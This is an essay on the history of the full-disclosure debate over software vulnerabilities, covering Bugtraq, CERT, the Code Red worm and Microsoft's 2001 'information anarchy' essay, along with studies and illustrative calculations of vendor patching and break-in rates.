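# Full disclosure of software flaws: Bugtraq, the "information anarchy" dispute of 2001, and what AI writers took from it

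## From closed lists to Bugtraq, 1988 to 1999

Full disclosure is the practice of publishing the details of a software security flaw so that the people who run the software, the company that made it, and anyone who wants to break in all learn of it at once. A movement for full disclosure grew in the 1990s around Bugtraq, an electronic mailing list. Its members held that software companies fix flaws only when publication forces them to. Critics replied that publication arms attackers. The dispute peaked in October 2001, when Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed full disclosure for a year of destructive worms (programs that spread on their own between vulnerable computers). Since 2019, writers on artificial intelligence have revisited the dispute.

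Suppose a university handles its mail on a machine running Unix, the family of operating systems that early Bugtraq was about, and a student notices that an oddly formed address makes the mail program overwrite any file she chooses. She has found a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. The vendor is the company or project that makes the program and can fix it. If the student writes a short script that uses the flaw to take control of the whole machine, that script is an exploit. A patch is a change the vendor makes to the program to remove the flaw, and it protects only those who install it.

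The student now has to decide whom to tell. Under bug secrecy, she tells the vendor or a closed group, and nobody sets a date for publication. Under full disclosure, she posts the details publicly, often with the script, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, which older texts call "responsible disclosure", she tells the vendor first and publishes once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. Her choice matters most to an administrator at another university who runs the same mail program and doesn't know he is exposed. If she posts the details, he can switch the program off that evening, but an intruder may read the message before he does.

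### Private reports and closed lists

In the early years of networked computing, people usually kept software flaws secret. Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that users and researchers who found a flaw would quietly alert the vendor, which would then, in theory, fix it.

Administrators also shared information about flaws among themselves. From 1989 to 1991 Neil Gorsuch ran the Security-Digest list, better known as Zardoz, which circulated weaknesses in systems and directions for finding them. Gorsuch approved subscribers case by case, mostly people who could show that they administered a machine. Members regularly worried that their postings would spread to hackers, who did hunt for the list's archives, and it was widely known that the list leaked. The list couldn't reach enough administrators to be useful and still stay secret. Anyone who obtained an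 archive had a catalogue of flaws that most administrators had never seen.

The more official channel was CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency formed it in November 1988, after a worm spread across the internet, and it operated from Carnegie Mellon University. People reported flaws to CERT, which checked them and contacted the vendors. According to the CERT Coordination Center's FAQ (1995), it published nothing about a vulnerability until a patch or workaround was available, though it also warned of attacks already under way.

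That rule left the timing to the vendor. To fix a privately reported flaw, engineers had to leave the next release, find the mistake, rebuild the program for every version customers still ran, and test the result. Announcing the fix meant telling customers that the product had been unsafe. The break-ins, meanwhile, happened on other people's machines at other people's expense. CERT could have given vendors a stronger reason to act by publishing the flaw, but it waited for the fix, so if a vendor never finished one, CERT's readers never heard of the flaw. From outside, a slow vendor looked as safe as a quick one, so customers who might have switched off the program or bought a different one had no reason to.

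Schneier wrote that many flaws went unfixed for years under this system, and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish. His account calls for some caution because he was looking back as an advocate of full disclosure. But Gene Spafford, a skeptic, described much the same thing at the time. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had been one of the most prolific contributors to Zardoz, defended CERT as a trusted route for bug reports. Yet in *FIRST and CERT* (1994), he conceded that not every vendor had responded, or responded quickly, and that CERT sometimes chased fixes "with great pain". He said the team was understaffed and mainly helped sites that intruders had already broken into.

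The advisories CERT did publish left out a good deal. Brian Martin, a security engineer, placed them in the vaguest of three grades of disclosure in *A Note on Security Disclosures* (USENIX, 2000), below full technical descriptions and working exploit code. He judged that they often gave administrators too little information to fix anything themselves. James Chacon (1994), an administrator at Kansas State University, nonetheless told Bugtraq that he had worked backward from a fair number of CERT's announcements to the actual problems. An intruder of similar skill could do the same, while an administrator with less time or training had only a warning and whatever patch the vendor had supplied.

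### Chasin's list

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on November 5, 1993, as a list that anyone could join. Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* contrasts it with CERT because posts went directly to readers, so nobody could delay a report or remove its details. The first message in the archive, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, used a recent CERT advisory as its subject line and explained how to exploit the flaw, which CERT had left out. Brian Bartholomew of the University of Florida, posting as bb (1993), thanked him for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise".

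The charter asked for this sort of message. The version sent to subscribers in *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (aleph1, 1996) said the list was for "*detailed* discussion of UNIX security holes: what they are, how to exploit", and how to fix them. It welcomed exploit programs and scripts as well as patches and workarounds. It also said that the list was not about breaking into systems. Chasin had said so from the start, but no charter could enforce this once a working script had gone out to every subscriber. A less noticed item invited members to describe their experiences with vendors and security organizations. Under the old system, a vendor's neglect of a report stayed between the company and the person who had sent it, but on Bugtraq customers could read about it.

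Goerzen and Coleman found people with NASA and MITRE addresses talking on Bugtraq with hackers who posted from private domains, and they argue that the modern "security researcher" took shape in such exchanges. In October 1994 Chasin returned from an absence, complained in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994) that the list had filled with chatter, and restated its charter. By May 19, 1995, according to his *From the moderator* (1995), Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers, and he had just removed 43 people in two days for abusing what he called a "healthy full disclosure security list". On June 5 he moved the list to netspace.org and, as he announced in *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR* (1995), began to screen posts before they went out.

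The list then went quiet for a time. On May 14, 1996, Elias Levy, who posted as Aleph One, announced that he was taking over until Chasin returned, with the same charter and rules. He stayed until October 2001, and that year he became one of full disclosure's public defenders. The list passed to the company SecurityFocus in July 1999. By February 2000 it had more than 40,000 subscribers, sixteen times as many as in May 1995, and administrators could no longer assume that only specialists read its messages.

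### The quarrel of 1994

A year after Bugtraq began, its members argued over whether publishing flaws really got vendors to act. A set of advisories from 8lgm, a British group for which Neil Woods and Karl Strickland spoke, prompted the argument. The list's index for that month, *Bugtraq* (1994), shows several of the advisories under November 27. Some concerned the Unix sold by SCO, the Santa Cruz Operation.

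The first complaint was that 8lgm had disclosed too little. Its earlier advisories had carried full details, but the new ones withheld the exploit until a patch existed. A member quoted in a reply by Alan Hannan (1994) asked why the policy had changed. In *In reply to comments about new policy*, Woods (1994) answered that he and Strickland still entirely supported full disclosure. He said that after much criticism of the old advisories, they had asked users how to write them, and users had chosen the new style.

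In a December 1994 thread, one member said that intruders had used 8lgm's advisories to take over machines and wipe out files, and were still doing so, and that nobody could do this with a CERT advisory. In reply, joshua geller (1994) said that an administrator who paid attention would hear of a hole from 8lgm before most of the "teenyboppers" did. That defense works only for administrators who read the list every day and can act on it the same day.

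Others looked for a compromise. John DiMarco of the University of Toronto, quoted by Doug Siebert (1994), proposed "time-lapsed full disclosure", which meant saying nothing until there was a patch, announcing the flaw and patch together, and releasing the remaining details some weeks later, though never a ready-made script. Pat Myrto (1994) welcomed this as what he had wanted all along, but then described a different plan. He would tell the vendor first, then publish a partial account with notice that the rest would follow in about a week, then publish everything, with a fix if possible. A vendor could still postpone publication indefinitely by doing nothing under DiMarco's plan, as it could under CERT's rule, but not under Myrto's. Much of the later argument about coordinated disclosure is about whether vendors should be able to do this.

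David Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm to CERT because the group posed a "credible threat" of disclosure in the near term, enough to make vendors react. He wrote that reporting a bug to CERT did nothing to motivate vendors. Christopher Klaus (1994) noted that SCO issued patches on November 30, less than a week after 8lgm posted its advisories, for a group of programs that included two named in them. He asked how long everyone would have waited if 8lgm had told only CERT and SCO.

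Spafford (1994) wrote on November 28 that he had "yet to see evidence" that full disclosure got good patches out faster. Based on his conversations with people at computer companies, he believed its only effect was that the companies sometimes released fixes with less testing, and some of those fixes did not fully work. He asked for verifiable evidence to the contrary. When a subscriber remarked that the list was already living through the experiment, Spafford (1994) answered that experiments need controls and a statistical basis, which recollection does not provide.

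The next day, Spafford (1994) argued at more length that a patch following a disclosure does not prove that the disclosure caused it. He compared members who counted patches after disclosures to pigeons that learn to peck at a key because food has sometimes happened to follow. The vendor may have been about to release the patch anyway, he wrote, and two or three cases prove nothing. He granted that most vendors could do better, some of them much better, but thought that many on the list preferred "extortion" to asking how to encourage them. He also wrote that the only exploit scripts he could recall seeing in the previous 18 months had come from Bugtraq, including all those his group had captured from clumsy intruders.

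That last observation is weaker than it sounds, because the clumsy intruders who leave scripts behind are also the most likely to depend on public ones. A careful intruder with a private exploit would not have shown up in Spafford's collection. The observation does establish that attackers were using what the list published, which some members would have preferred not to believe.

The best evidence for the other side came from Bela Lubkin, an SCO employee, who complained to the list on November 30. Lubkin (1994) wrote that SCO was "frantically working" on patches once 8lgm had told it that the group meant to post, and that 8lgm refused to wait for them. Within two hours Richard Huddleston (1994) had offered this to Spafford as the evidence Spafford had asked for. Lubkin then admitted that SCO had known of the bugs for quite a while. "We were slacking," he wrote, in a passage that rick (1994),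 a subscriber at Cornell, quoted on December 1. He explained that SCO's programmers had already fixed the source code for future versions but had not built patches for the products customers owned. Serious work on those patches began only when 8lgm said it would publish.

This is only one case, and Spafford had already said that one case would not be enough. His pigeon analogy doesn't quite apply, though, because Lubkin was not inferring a cause from the order of events. He worked for the vendor and was explaining why it had acted, against his employer's interest and in support of people he was angry with. But he was describing the effect of a threat. The work started before 8lgm published anything, and the advisories left out the exploit when they appeared. The members' favorite example therefore supports setting a deadline that the vendor believes in, but it is little evidence of whether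 posting the exploit would have added anything. In an exchange that Karl Strickland (1994) brought to the list on December 4, SCO's side thanked 8lgm for the bug reports and called the rest "infoterrorism".

Spafford's worry about hurried patches also found support from 8lgm, the group whose advisory had pressured Sun, another Unix vendor, into quickly patching its mail program. List members were arguing over how fast Sun had responded, and one noted that the patch that finally solved the problem had come months after the last advisory. Woods (1994) was harsher about the earlier patch, which he considered a step back because it made adding to other people's files harder but creating new ones easier.

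### The Arora study

The controls and statistics that Spafford wanted took more than a decade to arrive. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, by then Bugtraq's owner, to study how quickly vendors patched vulnerabilities. They found that disclosing a vulnerability before the vendor had issued a patch made the vendor 137 percent more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

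Another result seems to conflict with Miller's view of CERT. Vendors were slower with flaws that CERT had not handled, which suggests that reporting a flaw to CERT did have some effect on vendors, at least by the time of these data. The researchers thought the difference might reflect CERT's better communication with companies and the value of its analysis.

The study is a large improvement on counting patches after the fact, because it compares flaws that people published early with flaws they did not. It is still not an experiment, since flaws were not assigned to publication at random and people may handle dangerous flaws differently from trivial ones. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, showed how much this matters by plotting data the researchers had released, which it described as coming from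 the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. Without any adjustment, published flaws stayed unpatched *longer* than flaws known only to the vendor, contrary to the Bugtraq theory. The post's explanation was that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws first.

To separate the two effects, it fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for data on waiting times. The model estimates the chance that a flaw still unpatched today gets its patch today, and treats each circumstance as multiplying that chance:

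h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance after t days, each x is a circumstance (private or public, severity, year, type of vendor), and each β is that circumstance's weight, estimated from the data. The method can also use flaws that had no patch when the records ended. The blog estimated the weight on private disclosure at about 0.3, averaged over severity and year. Since exp(0.3) is about 1.35, it concluded that patches take 35 percent longer when the finder tells only the vendor. A revised model raised the figure to 63 percent.

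The first of those conclusions appears to be backward. The event in the model is the release of a patch, so a positive weight means that patches come sooner. This fits the positive weights for severe flaws and open-source software in the same output, since Arora and colleagues found quicker patching for both. On this reading, the printed coefficients make a privately reported flaw of average severity about 2.8 times as likely as a published one to be patched on a given day in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Because the effect changes direction within three years, it is weak evidence for either side. The model also fits poorly, as the blog says, with an R-squared (a measure of how much variation it explains) of 0.148.

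This shows that the answer depends heavily on how one adjusts for the kinds of flaws that people choose to publish, so the figure of 29 days is tentative. It doesn't overturn the 2006 estimate, which rests on a different compilation and model.

Neither analysis measured two of Spafford's other concerns. The first was the quality of patches, since both analyses count only days. The second was that fixing one flaw faster may delay fixes for others. Klaus reported that the vendors' security staff he had talked to gave published holes higher priority, which would move other flaws down the queue. A study that compares flaws with each other can therefore find a large benefit from disclosure even if the total amount of patching hasn't changed.

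In October 2000, CERT gave up the rule that Bugtraq members had complained about, according to Linux Today's *Bug Fixes Have No Profit Margin*. It would now give vendors 45 days and then publish the flaw whether or not a fix existed. Flaws reported privately to CERT in the data from 2001 to 2003 therefore usually had a publication deadline. The statistics compare immediate publication with something close to Myrto's 1994 plan. They cannot show how vendors would have behaved under the open-ended secrecy of 1988, for which Lubkin is still the best source.

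## Script kiddies, the window of exposure and Code Red, 2000 to August 2001

The studies of patching count the days until a vendor releases a fix, but the people who run the software care more about how many intruders get in. Break-ins can happen before the fix exists and, on machines whose owners haven't installed it, long afterward. In September 2000 Schneier proposed the "window of exposure", a measure that covers the whole period.

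### The window of exposure

Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, described the window of exposure as the area under a graph of danger against time. The graph starts near zero because nobody can use an undiscovered flaw. Danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, and how much it rises depends on whether the finder is a researcher or an intruder. It rises again as word spreads among security specialists, hackers, or both. Then somebody announces the flaw on Bugtraq or in a press release, and many more people learn of it.

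The danger rises most steeply when someone writes an exploit that others can run. Schneier wrote that it increases by orders of magnitude, since people can copy the tool for free and run it without understanding it. Script kiddies are attackers who run exploits they could not have written. A patch then reduces the danger, but only gradually, because many administrators install it late or never. Schneier didn't blame them. He wrote that there were too many patches and that vendors had tested a lot of them badly.

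One can shrink the area under the curve by limiting what attackers know, which lowers the curve, or by publishing the flaw to hurry the vendor, which shortens it. In 2000 Schneier thought that both approaches worked better in theory than in practice. One researcher's silence does not stop another from publishing, and a prompt patch does not protect people who don't install it. Early that year, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server that Microsoft had patched a year and a half before. Schneier instead proposed watching networks for attacks in progress, a service that his company, Counterpane, sold.

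Here is an example of the choice, with invented numbers. Suppose a flaw known only to a few intruders leads to 5 break-ins a day. If someone publishes it before there is a patch, script kiddies join in, break-ins rise to 60 a day, and the vendor needs 20 days to produce the patch. Whenever the patch arrives, another 1,000 break-ins follow on machines whose owners are slow to install it.

Publishing at once then leads to 60 × 20 + 1,000 = 2,200 break-ins. Keeping the flaw secret for T days, until the vendor releases a patch, leads to 5T + 1,000. The two are equal at T = 240, so immediate publication results in fewer break-ins only if the flaw would otherwise stay secret for more than 240 days. If the finder instead tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publication, and the vendor delivers a patch after 45 days, there are 5 × 45 + 1,000 = 1,225 break-ins. That is fewer than with immediate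 publication, and fewer than with any secret that would have lasted longer than 45 days.

The result depends most on the figure of 5 break-ins a day, and nobody outside the intruders' circle knows the true number. At 30 a day, 45 days of private notice would allow 1,350 break-ins before the patch, compared with 1,200 if the flaw were published at once, so immediate publication would be better. The two options are equal at just under 27 a day. The result also depends on whether the vendor meets the deadline. If it does nothing for 45 days, and the finder then publishes with a patch still 20 days off, the total is 2,425, slightly more than if the finder had published on the first day. Private notice still leads to fewer break-ins on average if the vendor has more than about a 19 percent chance of meeting the deadline.

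The 1,000 break-ins after the patch don't affect the comparison because their number is assumed to be the same in every case. This assumption may be false. If a published exploit brings in attackers who could not have broken in without it, it adds to the break-ins after the patch as well as before.

### Ranum's keynote

Schneier was joining a quarrel that Marcus Ranum had started on July 26, 2000, with a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Ranum was chief technology officer of Network Flight Recorder, which made intrusion detection software. "Full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies," he told the audience, according to *Silence the best security policy* (Lemos, 2000). He compared the people who wrote hacking tools, some of whom were in the room, to weapons dealers.

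Defenders of disclosure often said that hackers already knew about the flaws, so publication only informed everyone else. Ranum (2000), in the slides for the talk *Script Kiddiez Suck*, answered that some hackers knew but the script kiddies did not. He also said that researchers looked for many flaws purely in order to announce them. A security firm that found a hole got press coverage, and it benefited even more if the hole was in a rival's product. If nobody else would have found such a flaw for years, the number of break-ins a day before disclosure is close to zero rather than 5, and the researcher has created nearly all of the danger by looking for publicity.

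Ranum also rejected the idea that programmers needed the details to learn. He estimated that 99 percent of flaws belonged to well-known types, which teachers could explain without handing out a working attack on somebody's product. He wanted software that updated itself, and legal liability both for people who released exploits irresponsibly and for vendors who sold insecure products. In ;login:'s *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), he added that people who really wanted to help would announce a release two or three weeks ahead and tell users to turn off the vulnerable program.

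As evidence that disclosure had failed, he cited increasing break-ins and software that was as buggy as it had been five years earlier. This evidence is weak because the internet was also growing, and he could not say how many break-ins would have happened without disclosure. Spafford had raised much the same objection with Bugtraq's members in 1994.

Weld Pond, a pseudonymous researcher from the hacker group L0pht, replied in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*. He called the speech gutsy and agreed with a good deal of it. He wrote that publication could not make developers learn from old mistakes and only partly succeeded in getting users to patch. But he had no doubt that some flaws would have stayed unfixed for many months if their finders had not planned to publish. Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken no more than two weeks to fix the problems he reported. Researchers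 who never intended to publish told him that vendors treated them very differently.

The comparison is informal, and the L0pht's fame may have helped Pond as much as his intention to publish. But like Lubkin's admission from inside SCO, it supports the case for a credible threat to publish. Pond reported flaws to the vendor first, and said that most researchers did the same.

Pond also argued that although ending disclosure would mean fewer script kiddies defacing websites, attackers who could find their own flaws, or pay for them, would have months to use each one undetected. In the invented example, every break-in counts the same. If a skilled intruder does ten times the harm of a script kiddie, the 5 secret break-ins a day do as much harm as 50 by script kiddies, and publishing at once does less harm than giving 45 days of notice. Pond gave no figures for such attackers, and he probably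 had no way to get them.

### When the break-ins came

In December 2000, *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) added data to the argument. William Arbaugh was at the University of Maryland and the other two worked at CERT, whose records from 1996 to 1999 they used. For the three vulnerabilities with the most reported incidents, they counted only cases where an intruder had clearly got in through that flaw. They expected a curve much like Schneier's, rising until the patch and falling after it.

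They found that most of the break-ins came well after the patch. One example was phf, a small program that let visitors to a website search a staff directory. Jennifer Myers described its flaw on Bugtraq on February 5, 1996, and within weeks CERT and others explained how to correct it. The first known script for attacking it appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not climb steeply until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998. The curves for IMAP, a mail program, had a similar shape. Attacks on BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, died out sooner but still lasted about six months.

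In all three cases a patch had been available for at least a month before sites reported break-ins to CERT. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure itself, set off the widespread intrusions, and that existing patches could have prevented nearly all of them. The first conclusion gives some support to Ranum's position, and the second to Pond's.

The sample limits what either could claim. The three flaws were chosen because they had the most incidents, so they are likely to be flaws that somebody had scripted, and they cannot show how often a published flaw leads to few or no break-ins. The records also include only incidents that victims noticed and chose to report, so they probably miss most of the skilled intruders Pond worried about. Still, if the pattern is at all typical, the invented example has far too few break-ins after the patch (1,000) compared with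 before it (1,200). How long the vendor takes to release a patch would then matter less than how many people install it and how soon somebody writes a script.

### Code Red

A much larger case came in the summer of 2001, when eEye Digital Security, which sold protection for Microsoft's IIS web server, discovered that IIS did not check the length of certain requests before copying them into memory. An overlong request could overwrite neighboring memory and give the sender complete control of the machine. The flaw was in a component, installed by default with IIS, that handled the .ida files used to administer searches.

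eEye told Microsoft in May, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), and waited for a patch. On June 18 Microsoft (2001) released one, with a bulletin that thanked eEye for its help. The same day, Maiffret (2001), in *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, announced the flaw on Bugtraq and linked to the patch. Marc Maiffret was eEye's "chief hacking officer". His advisory had a section on how an attacker might exploit the flaw, and it promised a demonstration exploit within a few days. eEye changed its mind and never released one, as Ryan Russell (2002) of SecurityFocus later pointed out to people who kept saying that it had.

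Someone else, a programmer who signed as "hsj", wrote a working exploit dated June 21, and by June 27 it was circulating on a Windows security list. Around the start of July Maiffret (2001) forwarded it to a list for people who test systems by attacking them. When subscribers had trouble running it, he told them on July 7 that it worked but needed adjusting for American versions of Windows.

The worm appeared on July 12. Permeh and Maiffret (2001) analyzed it in *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* and named it partly after the soft drink that had kept them awake. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same internet addresses in the same order. At about 10:00 UTC on July 19, a version appeared in which each copy chose addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, a study from the internet measurement group CAIDA, counted more than 359,000 infected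 machines in under 14 hours. At the peak, CAIDA (2001) recorded more than 2,000 new infections a minute. The spread stopped at midnight only because the worm's author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website.

The patch was by then a month old. Moore and colleagues checked a fresh sample of the infected machines every day from July 24, and found that owners were slow to respond even after infection and heavy news coverage. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm began spreading again on August 1. Many of the machines seemed to be turned off in the evening and on again in the morning, like office computers. The researchers suspected that the users did not know they were running a web server, in which case even detailed advisories on Bugtraq would not have reached them.

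Microsoft's bulletin and eEye's advisory both show that the patch was out on June 18. Some accounts wrongly have eEye publishing before the patch existed, which would make this a different kind of case. A NewsFactor story said so in the fall of 2001, and Kim Zetter (2001) of PCWorld corrected it on a security mailing list. She wrote that, according to Maiffret, eEye had held its announcement back for an extra week because Microsoft was having trouble with the patch. Moore and colleagues make the same mistake as NewsFactor, dating the patch to June 26.

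### The charge against eEye

On August 10 Richard M. Smith, chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, criticized eEye in a Bugtraq post, *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?* (Smith, 2001). He called a consultancy's estimate that Code Red had cost $2 billion hype, but calculated that even a hundredth of that was $20 million. He asked why eEye had not given the details to Microsoft alone and told the public only that there was a problem and where to find the patch. Microsoft's own bulletin had given the public only that information. The reporter Dan Verton (2001) had already raised the matter on July 20, and compared the reaction to walking into a yard full of rabid dogs.

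Maiffret (2001) replied angrily within hours. He said Code Red was an almost identical copy of an April worm that had exploited an unpublished flaw in a different part of IIS, which handled .htr files, and that the author had not needed eEye's help for either worm. He also said Code Red broke in by a method that eEye had not described and that was better than eEye's. Finally, he argued that a vague bulletin would not have kept the flaw secret, because hackers could find it by comparing the files in a patch with the files it replaced. Five days later, Bugtraq's moderator, Levy (2001), repeated the first two points in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*.

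The point about method is strong for eEye's advisory, because if the worm did not use eEye's technique, the section describing it probably contributed little. The point about the earlier worm is weaker. In July, Permeh and Maiffret had said that the .htr flaw was "very old" and that eEye itself had discovered it. PCWorld reported that Microsoft had patched it in June 1999. In January 2000, Schneier had criticized eEye for publishing an IIS flaw from 1999, apparently this one, along with a hacking tool, after giving Microsoft a week to respond. Unless people confused two .htr flaws, the earlier worm is not an example of attackers managing without disclosure.

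Even if the flaw was secret, the earlier worm shows only that its author could write worms. Tim Toole, an administrator at Sandia National Laboratories who had helped find the earlier worm, told PCWorld that the author seemed to have waited for a new hole to be announced and then adapted the existing worm to exploit it. Levy accepted that the announcement had triggered Code Red, but thought Microsoft's bulletin was as likely to have done so as eEye's advisory.

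The largest gap in the defense is that Levy's essay does not mention hsj, whose working exploit for the flaw had been public for about two weeks when the worm appeared. Permeh and Maiffret denied that the worm was based on hsj's program because that program could not spread itself. But the worm's author already had a worm that could spread and needed only a way in through the new hole, which hsj's program provided. Russell credited the worm's author with inventing the encoding trick that made the break-in work, yet hsj's program had used the same trick three weeks earlier. This doesn't prove copying, since two skilled programmers can reach the same solution. Still, clearing eEye of blame would not clear full disclosure, because publishing a working exploit, as hsj did, is the plainest form of full disclosure.

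Smith also told PCWorld that eEye's analysis of the worm had helped someone improve it, a complaint that has received less attention. The analysis did point out that the worm kept trying the same addresses, and that truly random ones would have let it infect many more machines much faster. eEye released the analysis at 5:40 UTC on July 19, and a version of the worm with that fault corrected appeared a little over four hours later. This may be coincidence, since the worm's author had already had a week to notice the fault. On timing alone, though, this charge is more troubling than the one about the June advisory.

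eEye claimed benefits as well. IIS kept no record of these attacks in its logs, and Permeh and Maiffret said that people first noticed the worm through intrusion detectors whose makers had used eEye's details to recognize it. That is plausible, and Smith's short advisory would have made it harder. Their other claim, that administrators patch more readily once they have seen an exploit, fits the facts badly. hsj's exploit was public, and at least 359,000 machines were still unpatched.

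Smith's policy might have kept the details from attackers for only a matter of days, judging by one of the software flaws that Arbaugh and colleagues studied. On July 10, 1998, the University of Washington announced a second hole in its IMAP mail program and linked to a fix, but left out the details. Six days later an anonymous message on Bugtraq supplied them, together with a script. A delay of that length helps only the owners who patch during it, and in July 2001 most of the affected owners were not patching at all. Holding back the details might therefore have spared some machines, but probably not most of them.

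### Levy's case against closed groups

Critics of eEye had also proposed that vendors, security companies and chosen experts share the full details among themselves and tell the public only that a flaw existed. Levy thought people had forgotten Zardoz. He wrote that any group that large would leak, because some people who worked for security companies were also active in the hacker underground. He named three flaws in Unix and Microsoft software whose details had leaked from smaller groups.

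He also asked who would decide on admission, and whether corporate security staff would qualify, and if so, from the largest 100 companies or the largest 1,000. CERT had partly answered this with its Internet Security Alliance, which gave members early notice for $2,500 a year. Levy pointed out that a malicious hacker with a business name and a post office box could afford that. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and see from an update what was wrong, so he assumed the club would have to exclude such projects, along with developers of free security tools such as the scanner Nessus.

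Levy's company owned Bugtraq, and a successful closed group would have made the list less important, but his question about membership is still a good one. A narrow group leaves out people with machines to defend, and a broad one lets in people who will pass the details on. His argument from leaks is weaker than he wanted. A group that leaks after two months cannot keep a secret permanently, but it may still give a vendor 45 quiet days to write a patch. In the invented example, a leak would have to raise the secret break-ins from 5 a day to about 27 before publishing at once became the better choice.

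## Microsoft's "information anarchy" essay and the replies, October 2001 to 2007

In October 2001, two months after Smith blamed one company for one worm, Microsoft blamed the practice of full disclosure for five worms. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) told security researchers that the people who wrote the year's worms "needed help to devastate our networks", and that researchers had given it to them.

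### What Culp asked for

Culp defined information anarchy as deliberately publishing "explicit, step-by-step instructions" for exploiting a flaw, without regard for how others might use them. He granted that the worms depended on flaws that vendors had left in Windows, Linux and Solaris (Sun's version of Unix). But he thought complex software would always have flaws, so how people handled them mattered a great deal.

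His main evidence was five worms: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. He said that each had exploited flaws using techniques from instructions that someone had already published, and that some had copied the published code and file names.

Culp then addressed the three benefits that defenders claimed. The first was that details help administrators protect their machines. Culp answered that administrators need a patch or a workaround, and can apply either without knowing how the attack works, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. The second was that a public exploit pushes users to patch. He replied that few people had installed the patches that existed long before the worms, in some cases for a year. The third was that disclosure puts pressure on vendors. He warned that if discussing flaws openly always led to attacks, vendors would "have no choice but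 to find other ways to protect their customers", but he didn't say what those ways were.

The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* (2001) reported the essay on October 18, but its headline went further than Culp had. He wanted researchers to report a flaw to the vendor, work with it on the patch, and then publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do, and how users could protect themselves. He also approved of tools that check for a flaw without breaking in, if only a legitimate administrator could use them. He did not want new laws. In *Security Woes*, Lemos (2001) asked him what Microsoft could do about a hacker who posted an exploit anyway. Culp said the company was "not the world's policeman" and was asking only for self-restraint.

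Some critics missed this, including Davies (2001), who wrote in *Keeping Security Issues in the Open* that Culp wanted researchers to share what they knew only with the vendor. Culp wanted that only until there was a patch. His rule for publication was close to the one CERT had followed until 2000 and to DiMarco's 1994 plan on Bugtraq, except that DiMarco would eventually have released the technical details. None of the three set a deadline for the vendor to finish.

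### What the five worms prove

Culp told Lemos that the five worms settled the old argument "with actual data and conclusively". But his essay gave no dates for the patches or exploits, and did not identify any of the published code he said the worms had copied.

Code Red supports Culp's claim about published instructions, because hsj's exploit was public about two weeks before the worm appeared. It fits less well with his claim that the patches came "long before" the worms, since it appeared 24 days after its patch. It is also a poor example of his complaint that published instructions let "relative novices" build destructive programs, because its author had probably written a working worm before.

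Even if all five worms did use published exploits, this is weaker evidence than Culp thought. He started with worms that had spread and looked back for a published exploit. Measuring the danger of publication would also require counting the published exploits that nobody turned into a worm and the break-ins through unpublished flaws. Worm writers will use public code if it is available, but that doesn't tell us what they would have done without it. They might have given up, bought an exploit, or worked one out from the patch.

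Jericho (2001), in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, gave a reason to expect that some authors would have managed without publication. Jericho wrote that an exploit first leaked from a small circle to a large number of people, and often reached Bugtraq only shortly afterwards. If this was usual, many attackers already had the exploit by the time the public did. But a leak among hackers reaches fewer people than a mailing list with tens of thousands of subscribers, so publication could still have added attackers.

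William Arbaugh agreed with Culp's causal claim and was better placed to make it, because his study of CERT's records had found that break-ins surged after somebody automated the attack. He said in eWeek's *Reining in Exploits* that "the release of the exploit code is what causes all of the problems." He added that someone would always release it, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on self-restraint.

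### Fire in the movie house

Culp had compared his request to asking people to stop yelling "fire" in a crowded movie house. Levy (2001) replied on October 21 that Culp "has entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". Schneier made the same reply in November and added that blaming the person who disclosed a flaw was like jailing the first person to see the flames.

This is a good answer to a vendor that wants to keep a flaw quiet, and it has force against Culp's position on the weeks before a patch exists, when he would not have warned users. It doesn't address the rest of what he asked. Once the patch was out, he was willing to announce the flaw and tell users how to protect themselves, but he objected to publishing instructions for exploiting it.

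Levy also argued that an attacker needs opportunity, capability and motive, and that Culp's approach had to fail because it targeted only capability. But if an attack needs all three, removing any one would prevent it. Levy's conclusion follows only if attackers will get the capability regardless, which was the point in dispute.

### Do administrators need the exploit?

Lasser (2001), in *Keep Security Censorship Away From Linux*, raised a more practical objection to the aspirin comparison. Lasser wrote that it might hold on small networks, but that no single administrator can log in to every machine on a large one, so trying the exploit is sometimes the only way to find out which servers are vulnerable. Commercial scanning tools could do this more safely, but their makers took too long to add checks for new flaws. Lasser, who coordinated a project to make Linux more secure, called running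 exploits a last resort, because they can crash a working server and some published ones contained a hidden back door for their authors.

Culp approved of safe checking tools, which partly answers this objection. The remaining dispute is over flaws for which no safe test exists. Culp thought it better to build no tool for these, which would leave Lasser's administrator without one to check for them.

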